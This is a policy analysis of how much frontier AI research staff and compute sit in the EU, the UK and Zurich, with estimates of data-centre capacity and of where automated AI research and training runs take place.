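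Few other EU developers affect the frontier. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, once trained large language models to compete with OpenAI, but in 2024 it shifted to helping companies and governments use AI. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes some of the leading image generators. Its founders helped develop latent diffusion, a method that creates images in compressed form and so needs less compute. But image generation contributes little to automated AI research, which depends mostly on reasoning and code.

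### The laboratories in Zurich

Zurich became a centre of AI research largely because of Google. The company has about 5,000 employees there, in one of its largest engineering offices outside the United States. Most of them work on products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. A smaller group belonged to Google Brain and became part of Google DeepMind when Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023.

In 2020, researchers from Google's Zurich and other offices introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Many later models, at Google and elsewhere, use a version of it to interpret images.

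Other laboratories then hired from the same group. In December 2024 OpenAI recruited Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had co-written the vision transformer paper, to start a Zurich office. All three left for Meta in mid-2025. Neil Houlsby, who also co-wrote that paper, joined Anthropic in 2025 to set up its Zurich team. Anthropic has described the office as focused on research.

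The size of these teams in late 2026 is uncertain. OpenAI's office lost its founders within about half a year, so the December 2024 announcement is poor evidence of what the company does there now. Anthropic still lists Zurich among its offices. Google's figure of 5,000 employees is only a very loose upper limit on the number of DeepMind researchers in the city.

EU and British orders have no force in the Zurich offices, so only the Swiss authorities could compel staff there to stop their research. Germany could in principle forbid its citizens to do certain research in Zurich, but it could enforce the ban only against those who returned to Germany or had property there.

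Researchers elsewhere could also move to Switzerland to avoid a halt. A company facing one in Paris could ask its staff to work from Zurich on the same American cluster. EU citizens can already work in Switzerland under a free movement agreement, so the company might need only desks and laptops there, unless the halt order also restricted travel or Switzerland adopted a similar halt.

### Research staff in the EU, the UK and Zurich

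The UK probably has more frontier researchers than the EU. Google DeepMind has between 1,000 and 2,000 staff in the UK, though not all of them are researchers, and Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 90 known researchers in London.

Mistral's engineers and the staff of Google's Paris centre would total about 720 people if all the engineers worked in the EU and Google had filled all 300 places at the centre. That figure overstates the two companies' frontier research staff in the EU, because it includes Mistral engineers in America and Google staff who work on other products. But it leaves out AMI Labs and whatever remains of Meta's laboratory, whose staff numbers are uncertain. The EU total is therefore likely to be in the hundreds.

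The number of frontier researchers in Zurich is harder to estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI probably have small teams there, so the total depends mainly on how many of Google's Zurich employees work for DeepMind. Even if Zurich has fewer frontier researchers than Paris, it could weaken a European halt, because Google and Anthropic could give urgent work to Zurich staff who already have access to their systems.

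## How much AI compute stands in the EU and the UK?

The EU and the UK together probably host between 2% and 4% of the world's AI compute. The most complete public list of European AI data centres puts their capacity at no more than 1,398 MW by the end of 2026, out of 2,054 MW for all of Europe. Norway, which is outside both, has almost a third of the European total. One American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, already has nearly as much capacity as the EU and the UK combined.

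All these figures are estimates, because nobody publishes a complete register of AI chips or the buildings that hold them. Some estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, usually because researchers counted different things.

### How researchers estimate compute

Satellite images provide some of the best evidence. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then studies images and permits to work out how much equipment each site has. Cooling equipment is especially useful. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the chillers and fans outside a building show roughly how much power the computers inside can use.

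Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a worked example. In September 2025 Epoch counted 121 chillers at the site, enough to support about 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed in a stock market filing that its first cluster there had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch took this to mean the servers alone and estimated the site's IT power at 239 MW. For June 2026 the filing implied at least 830 MW of server power, while the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the electricity supply about 900 MW. Epoch's estimate was 946 MW. So even at one of the best-documented sites in the world, the power estimate could be off by a tenth.

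Most European sites have had less scrutiny. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites in September, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and most of the large ones are in the United States. For the rest of Europe, researchers rely mainly on company statements, which are easy to collect. But a company may announce a data centre years before it opens, or announce one it never builds.

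A third approach uses chip sales. Epoch AI tracks how many chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon the major buyers have acquired. This method covers chips in buildings that nobody has photographed. It is less useful for questions of jurisdiction because it identifies the buyer but not the building, so a chip that Microsoft bought could be in Ireland or Iowa.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

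Researchers measure capacity either by the electricity the computers can draw or by the speed of the chips. The H100-equivalent, the usual unit of speed, compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch warns that real performance also depends on the task.

The two measures can rank the same sites differently. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW but 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene gets over 50% more processing speed per megawatt because its chips use electricity more efficiently.

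Newer chips widen such differences. The first AI building at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, has 33 MW and about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 970 per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*. Epoch expects a second building to add 200 MW and 440,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, or 2,200 per megawatt, so a megawatt that opens next year could provide more than twice as much compute as one running today.

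The choice of unit matters most for China, which has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only 5% measured in H100-equivalents. It matters less for comparisons between Europe and the United States, because both mostly use the same American chips.

Megawatt figures are also ambiguous because a company may announce the electricity supply for a whole site, whereas Epoch usually compares sites by IT power. Cooling and other equipment add another 20% to 50% to the IT power. Data centres draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average.

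### Where chips stand and who owns them

At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus runs the site, London-based Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. One could call this compute Portuguese, British or American, based on the building, the owner or the user. The building matters most for an order to switch the machines off.

Counting chips by their owner's home country would overstate how much compute is in the UK. The British company Nscale planned to deploy 300,000 Nvidia chips worldwide and committed up to 58,640 of them to its UK projects (Nscale, 2025), so about four-fifths would be outside the UK.

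It would also assign too little compute to Europe as a whole, because American companies own so much of the world's compute, including some in Europe. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute Epoch tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Next Web reported in May that the three big American cloud companies provide most of Europe's cloud capacity.

Even European data-centre owners often serve American users. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in a September 2026 essay that most data centres under construction in Europe serve American technology giants. *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊* (冯, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives Draghi's explanation that investors want long contracts before they pay for a data centre, and that American cloud companies and AI laboratories sign them. European demand is spread over millions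 of firms that tend to buy compute a year at a time, so companies like Nscale sell most of their capacity to American customers.

### The estimate of 2 GW for Europe

The most detailed public count by location comes from Europe 2031, a group of researchers and writers who published a scenario for Europe's future with AI. They compiled a database of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW, using company press releases, trade publications, local newspapers and Epoch's data. Their *Compute Forecast*, last updated in June 2026, projects that European capacity will reach around 2 GW by the end of 2026. The group estimates that Europe currently has roughly 5% of world compute.

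Bertin Martens and Tillman Schenk used the same database for a policy brief published on 10 September by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. They put operational capacity at about 2 GW, or nearly 5% of the world total, and wrote that the United States had nearly 18 times as much (reported in Winer (2026), *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*).

Those two figures don't fit together well. If Europe has nearly 5% and the United States has nearly 18 times as much, the American share would be between 80% and 90%. Draghi puts it at 75%, and Europe 2031 projects a little under 70% by 2031. With Draghi's 75% and a European share of 5%, the ratio would be 15 to 1. The ratio of 18 may come from a different estimate of American capacity, so it is safer to say that the United States has around fifteen times as much compute as Europe.

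Counting chips gives much smaller numbers. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* puts Europe's operational capacity in early 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. At the Sines ratio, 123,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 130 MW. RAND probably included only large clusters it could confirm, since its American figure is less than a tenth of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated manufacturers had delivered worldwide. RAND's US-to-Europe ratio of about 11 to 1 is more useful than its totals and is not far from the other ratios.

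The Europe 2031 database could also undercount AI capacity. It leaves out ordinary data centres that nobody has labelled as AI sites, on the assumption that they host little AI capacity. That assumption is hard to check, and the large cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI chips, run many of these data centres. Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* cites an industry association's figure of 14,784 MW for all European data centres in 2025, about seven times the AI total. If AI chips used 5% of the remaining capacity, they would add over 600 MW.

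### The split by country

The 2 GW that Martens and Schenk described as the EU's includes capacity in Norway, Iceland, the UK and Switzerland. Winer added up the database's entries by country on 6 December and found 1,074 MW in the 27 member states and 980 MW, nearly half the total, in the other four countries. Norway alone had 656 MW, more than France, Finland and Sweden combined.

Winer's published count has no separate figure for the UK. Subtracting Norway's 656 MW from the 980 MW for Norway, the UK, Iceland and Switzerland leaves 324 MW for the other three. By this count, the EU and the UK together have at most 1,074 + 324 = 1,398 MW, or 68% of the European total. If the European total is 5% of world compute, they have at most 3.4% of world compute.

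| Area | Capacity expected by end of 2026 | Share of European total | Share of world, if Europe has 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (27 states) | 1,074 MW | 52% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 656 MW | 32% | 1.6% |
| UK, Iceland and Switzerland | 324 MW | 16% | 0.8% |
| Total | 2,054 MW | 100% | 5% |

The UK's own share must be below 0.8%, since Iceland has long attracted data centres with its cheap electricity and Switzerland has some too. A British order that covered every AI chip in the country would affect less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

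The world total is also uncertain. A European total of 2,054 MW is 5% of about 41 GW. Europe 2031 estimates world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach 66 GW by the end of the year, and the EU and the UK would have only 2.1% of it. Epoch's figures imply a smaller world total. Its 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, and if they represent about 44% of the world, the total is around 36 GW and the share of the EU and the UK is at most 3.9%. This estimate is rough because the 44% dates from September, when the database had fewer sites, and refers to compute rather than power.

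Borders may also help explain why older estimates disagree. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* took a 4.8% share for Europe from Epoch's 2025 study of AI supercomputers, while Europe 2031 cites the same study for a share of 6% to 7%. The smaller figure may leave out Norway and other countries outside the EU.

### Comparison with single American sites

Epoch estimated from images taken on 28 October 2026 that Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power. That is more than the 1,074 MW Winer counted for the whole EU and 89% of the upper limit for the EU and the UK together. If anything, the comparison overstates Europe's capacity, because the European list includes sites that companies only expect to finish by the end of December, and some of its figures may include power for cooling. With cooling, Colossus 2 would come to about 1,680 MW.

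The result is similar when measured in chips. Sines and Colossus 2 have between 970 and 1,184 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At those ratios, 1,398 MW would hold 1.4 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.475 million at Colossus 2. Together, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more power than all the sites on the European list, including those in Norway.

Colossus 2's IT power has risen about fivefold in a year, from 239 MW in October 2025. On 6 December Elon Musk wrote that it would roughly double within about 30 days, which would bring it to 2.5 GW. Epoch projects a lower figure, 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027. Either would put the site well above the EU and the UK combined.

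European capacity is spread over many smaller sites. The largest EU site on the list, in the French town of Béthune, has 120 MW, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Silicon Continent pointed out in 2025 that 4.8% of world compute would be enough to work close to the frontier if it were in a few large facilities. RAND proposes addressing this with distributed training, which splits one training run between data centres and would let Europeans use their existing chips as a single resource.

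### The largest sites in the EU and the UK

Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, is building the Béthune site in a former tyre factory. Sterling of Reuters reported in February that the company planned 240 MW there, with the first part online by late summer and roughly half running by the end of 2026. The 120 MW on the Europe 2031 list matches that year-end target, so it is a forecast.

Mistral's main French data centre is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, where the company announced about 44 MW. It plans another in Borlänge, Sweden. If the 3,800 chips it used to train Large 4 resemble those at Sines, they would draw about 10 MW and amount to nearly 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of Colossus 2.

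The public supercomputers are of a similar size. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of the same chips. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map, puts British public capacity at 22 "AI-exaflops" out of a planned 420. At the map's conversion rate, that is about 5,600 H100-equivalents today and 106,000 if the government completes the plan.

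Nebius also runs a cluster in the UK. It is in an Ark Data Centres building in Surrey, rather than in London itself, according to *Nebius Launches Nvidia GPU Cluster in London, UK* (Oladimeji, 2025). Its first phase has 4,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Site | Owner of the chips | User | Capacity | Running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Béthune, France | Nebius | Cloud customers | 120 MW due by end of 2026; 240 MW planned | First phase due late summer 2026; not confirmed |
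| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Mistral | Mistral and its customers | About 44 MW announced | Mistral has at least 3,800 chips running across its European sites |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 33 MW; 32,000 H100-equivalents | Yes |
| JUPITER, Germany | Public (EU and Germany) | Researchers and some companies | About 24,000 H100-equivalents | Yes, since 2025 |
| Longcross, Surrey, UK | Nebius | Cloud customers | About 10,000 H100-equivalents in first phase | Yes, since November 2025 |
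| Isambard-AI, Bristol, UK | Public (UK) | Researchers | About 5,400 H100-equivalents | Yes, since 2025 |
| Loughton, Essex, UK | Nscale | Microsoft | 50 MW planned, rising to 90 MW | No |
| Stargate UK, several sites | Nscale | OpenAI | Up to 8,000 chips planned at first | No; paused in April 2026 |

The table leaves out AI chips in the general data centres of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The number of these chips is not public, and it could be larger than the number at any site listed. To find all the AI compute on their territory, officials would have to ask those companies or, as Epoch does, look for unusual cooling equipment and electricity use.

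### Delayed and paused projects

The clearest example of slippage is Stargate Norway, a project near the Arctic town of Narvik that OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced in 2025. Converge Digest's *Stargate Norway aims to lead Europe's AI infrastructure* describes a plan for 230 MW and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The Europe 2031 database still lists the full 230 MW, which makes it the largest European site for this year.

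Epoch AI found no building in operation at Narvik in July. Its *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, updated in August, projects 92 MW by the end of December. Microsoft has probably replaced OpenAI as the user. If Epoch is right, the European total is up to 138 MW too high, although part of the gap could arise because only one of the figures includes cooling. This does not change the limit for the EU and the UK, but it shows that a list based on announced dates can include capacity that has not been built.

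Some Norwegian projects are late, but Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists a 42 MW site in the south of the country that has probably been running since July 2025, with about 51,000 H100-equivalents. The site is larger than Sines. OpenAI may be using it, but Epoch marks this as speculative.

In Britain, Nscale announced two large projects in September 2025. Converge Digest's *Nscale confirms UK expansion with Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI* gives the original dates. A Loughton site for Microsoft was due to open in the first quarter of 2027 with 23,040 chips. Stargate UK, for OpenAI, was due to start in early 2026 with up to 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000.

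OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. The Loughton project continues, but The Energy Mag's *Nscale's £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that its 90 MW grid connection was not expected to be ready in 2027. Nscale told the newspaper it remained fully committed to the site. At the Sines ratio, Loughton's first chips would amount to about 58,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the UK's public capacity, so the delay significantly affects the British total.

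Data centres across Europe have trouble getting grid connections. *Europe is hungry for AI data centres* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a study that found queues of up to a decade and some facilities running at half capacity. Developers have responded by building outside the five established markets, which include Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam and Paris. Those markets received only 37% of the roughly 700 MW added in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *63% of Europe’s new data centre capacity is now going somewhere other* (2026). Draghi puts building times at 24 months in the United States and 42 months in Germany, and blames permits and grid connections for most of the difference.

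### Gigafactories, Mistral's gigawatt and the French campuses

The EU is paying for some compute of its own. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) describes 19 "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers, and a call in July 2026 for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". European investment in supercomputers and AI factories is expected to total €10 billion between 2021 and 2027.

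Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* defines an AI factory as adding up to 25,000 H100-equivalents to a supercomputer, and a gigafactory as having at least 100,000. Seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now. They could be larger, but a call for proposals only starts the process. At German building speeds, a project approved in early 2027 would open in the second half of 2030.

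European firms including the chip-machine maker ASML, the consultancy Capgemini and the travel technology company Amadeus have made multi-year commitments to buy compute that Mistral has yet to build. The contracts are meant to help Mistral finance 1 GW of capacity by 2030. Draghi sees this as a model for overcoming scattered demand. One gigawatt would almost double the EU's present capacity, but it would be only 0.3% of the world total if that reaches about 300 GW by then, as Europe 2031's growth rates imply.

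The largest plans are in France. Sacra's *France's 1 GW Sovereign AI Campus* describes a project by the cloud company Fluidstack that would run on French nuclear power and cost €10 billion in its first phase. Another campus, planned for Fouju, south-east of Paris, would reach 1.4 GW with backing from Mistral, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. In 2025 Silicon Continent noted that France was building what would be the world's eleventh-largest data centre, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. None of these campuses will be close to full size in 2026, since the largest EU site on the list for that year is Béthune, at 120 MW.

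Start Campus has a comparable project in Portugal. It wants to expand its Sines site to 1.2 GW by 2030, but only one of the six planned buildings now runs AI chips.

### The forecast to 2031

Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of world compute will rise from about 5% now to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly above 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would keep growing, reaching almost 21 GW in 2031, but its share would fall after 2028 because the rest of the world would build faster, bringing global capacity to about 370 GW.

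Capacity inside the EU would grow faster than capacity in Europe as a whole. By 2031 France would have 37% of European capacity, while Norway's share would drop from 32% to 9%. Even if Europe's share of world compute were the same in 2031 as today, the combined share of the EU and the UK could rise from 3.4% to close to 5%. Most of the gain would be in France, where a halt would depend heavily on the French government.

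The forecast depends on companies finishing most of what they have announced. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some projects may never open, but expects plans that are not yet public to partly offset this. That was reasonable in June, but the evidence from Narvik and Loughton suggests that delays will outweigh unannounced plans, at least for the next two years. If companies built only half the planned capacity by 2031 and the world total stayed the same, Europe would have about 2.8% of it.

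The forecast also requires a recent decline to reverse. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at about 5% now, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. The predicted peak of 8% in 2028 is particularly doubtful because it depends on several very large sites opening on time, and a delay of one or two years could eliminate it.

World capacity in 2031 is even harder to predict. Europe 2031 starts from an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project and assumes that growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because of limits on the machines that print advanced chips. It checks the result against an estimate of 700 such machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast requires. Faster growth elsewhere would reduce Europe's share even if every European project opened on schedule.

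Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reports that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager has called for Europe to have 15% of world compute by 2030. Europe 2031 has a similar scenario for 2031, in which most of the increase comes from the United States' share, because chip factories are already working close to their limits and sending more chips to Europe leaves fewer for others. A 15% share of 300 GW would be 45 GW, more than twenty times what Europe has now. Because large data centres take years to build, most of that capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031, even if governments had decided on it in 2026.

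## Where does automated AI research run?

Almost all automated AI research at the leading American laboratories probably runs in the United States, even when the person directing it is in London or Zurich. The companies do not publish which work they do at which site, so this conclusion is based mainly on where their largest clusters are. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a leading model in the EU or the UK. But a few EU clusters could now train, in about three months, a model of the size Anthropic reports for most of its 2026 releases.

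### One research task, step by step

Suppose a researcher in London wants to know whether a model gets better at fixing software if its training data includes more examples of failed programs. The researcher types the question into a laptop and sets a limit on how much compute the work may use. This step happens in London and produces a few sentences of text.

An AI agent in a data centre then reads the notes from earlier experiments, decides to train four small models on different mixtures of data, and writes the code. All of this is inference. The agent also uses an ordinary server to store its files and test the code.

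Once the code works, the agent sends it to a scheduler, the program that shares out a cluster's chips. The cluster trains the four models, perhaps for six hours, and tests them. The cluster may be in a different building or country from the agent, since the code is small enough to send anywhere. Training data is much larger, so laboratories have a reason to run experiments close to where they store it.

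The results come back as scores and error messages. If one of the four runs crashes, the agent can fix the code and restart it while the researcher sleeps.

The researcher might then read a summary in the morning and choose the next experiment. If the agent chooses it instead, the research can continue without any further activity in London.

### Where four laboratories do this work

Anthropic rents its compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists Amazon and Google as its main suppliers, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, around 40% of Anthropic's compute was at a single American site, the campus Amazon built for it in Indiana. The campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, equivalent in computing power to 470,000 H100s.

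OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It had an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, almost as much as the 2 GW forecast for all of Europe at the end of 2026. Most of OpenAI's chips must therefore be outside Europe, but these figures don't show what it runs on the rest.

It is harder to tell where Google runs its AI research. DeepMind uses chips that its parent company allocates to it, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of that compute supports frontier AI rather than Google's other business. Google owns data centres in several EU countries, so some Gemini experiments could run there.

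Of the four, only Mistral does much of this work on European machines. It trained Large 4 on them and probably runs its smaller experiments on them too.

| Laboratory | People who set goals and choose next steps | Agents (inference) | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | California, London and other offices (disclosed) | Google's data centres, mostly American (inferred) | Google's data centres, mostly American (inferred) |
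| Anthropic | United States, London and Zurich (disclosed) | Rented data centres, mostly American (inferred) | Rented data centres, probably including the Indiana campus (inferred) |
| OpenAI | United States and London (disclosed) | Rented data centres, mostly American (inferred) | Rented data centres, mostly American (inferred) |
| Mistral | Mostly Paris (inferred) | European data centres, unless staff use American agents (inferred) | European data centres (disclosed for Large 4, inferred for smaller experiments) |

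### How automated the research had become by late 2026

The best evidence is about Anthropic. Its essay *When AI builds itself*, which 53AI republished in Chinese and English, divides building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and supervise training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and judge what to try next. Engineering is more automated, with Claude writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software.

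Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 counts only the work that AI "leads", which is a stricter measure than how much code it writes. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI "leads" when it makes consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research, and that Anthropic distinguishes this from AI that "collaborates" with people. So in August people were still leading about three-quarters of the work or sharing it with AI.

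METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has made the most thorough outside measurement. It spent about 11 weeks, ending in late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR believed AI was the main reason, but found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

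This finding covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the finding is better evidence than the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) criticised that survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

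Economists and AI researchers also disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's estimate was 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, because a company with faster researchers would also buy more chips to test their ideas. His argument uses a simple model:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

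Labour here includes people and AI agents. Doubling it multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.46 if compute stays the same, because many new ideas can't be tested until chips are available. But compute has grown quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its research compute also quadrupled in a year, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.87 with no extra labour.

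That calculation overstates the role of compute, because it ignores that good ideas get harder to find and treats spending as if it were chips. It still makes me doubt the 80% figure. METR ruled out growth in the compute used to train models as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for research. If he is right, agents speed up research much less when they have no large cluster to run experiments on.

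The rate of automation at OpenAI and Google could be higher or lower than at Anthropic. All three have a commercial reason to automate more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this.

### Experiments, final training runs and inference

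The same filing gives the newest figures on how a leading laboratory divides its compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Serving customers took a larger share in 2025, about 40%, when Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI.

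Research compute covers experiments, research agents and the final training runs that produce released models. Companies rarely publish how they divide compute among these, but the size of the final runs allows a rough estimate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

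An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for training. A training run achieves perhaps 35% to 40% of that, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 70 to 80 million hours of H100 time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024 for compute equivalent to one H100. At that price the run would cost around $150 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's bill for the half-year.

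Even six such runs in six months would have accounted for only about a tenth of the bill. Anthropic's largest models probably cost more, and prices have changed since 2024, so the true share could be two or three times as high, but still a minority of the research compute. The rest must have gone on experiments, research agents and models that Anthropic did not release. In an older estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI also found that final training runs of released models took only a minority of research compute in 2024.

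Many experiments in automated AI research need far fewer chips than a final training run, so a medium-sized European cluster could run plenty of them.

### Whether anyone has trained a leading model in Europe

Mistral Large 4 is probably the strongest model with a disclosed European training site, and it was well behind the leading models when it was released. The American laboratories seldom disclose where they train. In 2023, Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres that it did not name, so part of a leading model's training could have taken place in Europe.

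A frontier model is unlikely to have been trained entirely in Europe. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips on an American campus has little reason to use a much smaller cluster abroad for its most important training run. Researchers in London help develop Gemini, but that is not evidence that it is trained there, because they can start a run in any Google data centre.

### Whether a European cluster could train one

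The time a training run takes depends on four numbers:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A cluster of 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips would draw about 31 MW by Epoch AI's figures for server power, or 37 to 46 MW with cooling. Mistral announced about 44 MW for its main site south of Paris, so the site could hold roughly this many chips.

Epoch rates the GB200, the previous version of the chip, at 2.53 H100s, or 5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit speed is half that, 2.5 × 10^15. Nvidia specifies about the same 16-bit speed for the GB300, which improves mainly in memory and 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's tables also list a figure twice as high, but that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, which is rarely possible in training.

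The 13,800 chips together have a peak speed of 3.45 × 10^19 operations a second. They would take about three months to complete 10^26 FLOP (96 days at 35% utilisation, or 84 days at 40%).

The same sum works for other sites, using their approximate speed in H100-equivalents:

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP at 35–40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,400 | 540–620 |
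| Mistral's 3,800 chips, EU | 9,600 | 305–350 |
| Nebius in Surrey, UK (first phase) | 10,000 | 290–335 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 120–140 |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | 90–105 |
| 13,800 GB300 chips | 34,900 | 84–96 |
| Loughton, UK (first chips, not yet open) | 58,000 | 50–58 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | About 2 |

Sines could therefore train a model of this size in about three months, and JUPITER in four or five. The known British clusters would need most of a year or longer, at least until Loughton opens.

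These times are optimistic. They assume that one team gets every chip at the site for the whole period, but Microsoft uses Sines and many research groups share JUPITER. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that the operations also include reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task, which usually uses the chips less efficiently than the first stage of training. However, 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time by up to half.

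The resulting model would not necessarily be as good as a Claude model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be five to eight times as large as the one that produced Large 4, but Anthropic believes it gets more from each operation than most developers do. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes this view from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. A European developer would need comparable methods, while an American laboratory that rented the cluster would bring its own.

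Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the 2026 models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models used more than 10^26 operations and guesses that the model Anthropic has delayed until January will need about 1.5 × 10^27. Training that model would take the 13,800 chips three to four years. A European cluster of this size could train something like a typical 2026 model, but it would be too slow to compete on the largest ones.

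Smaller runs may be more worrying for regulators. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. The 13,800 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP in eight to ten days.

### Customer services and copies of weights in Europe

American laboratories seem to use European data centres mainly to serve customers. Amazon and Google have sold access to Claude from sites in Europe, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI's models. Many European companies want access from European sites because they have to keep their data in the region.

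This means copies of the weights are very likely in Europe. To run a model, its weights must be held in memory, either on one chip or split across a group of chips working together. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Four GB300 chips have just enough memory for that, so a copy fits in a small part of one rack.

Some services store customers' data in Europe but process their questions in the United States, so they don't need model weights in Europe. The copies of weights that are in Europe probably belong to released models. Laboratories are more likely to use their strongest internal models for their own research. Since no customers use those models, their weights may never leave a few well-guarded sites.

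A government that seized one of these racks might not get a usable model. Operators usually encrypt stored weights, and the copy in the chips' memory disappears when the power goes off.

### Research agents on the same machines

Research agents also run by inference, so the chips that answer customers' questions can run them. The same chips might summarize a contract for one request and look for a faster way to train a model for the next. An agent could run on a rack in Portugal and send its experiments to a cluster in Indiana. Messages cross the Atlantic in a fraction of a second, a delay that hardly matters when an agent works for hours.

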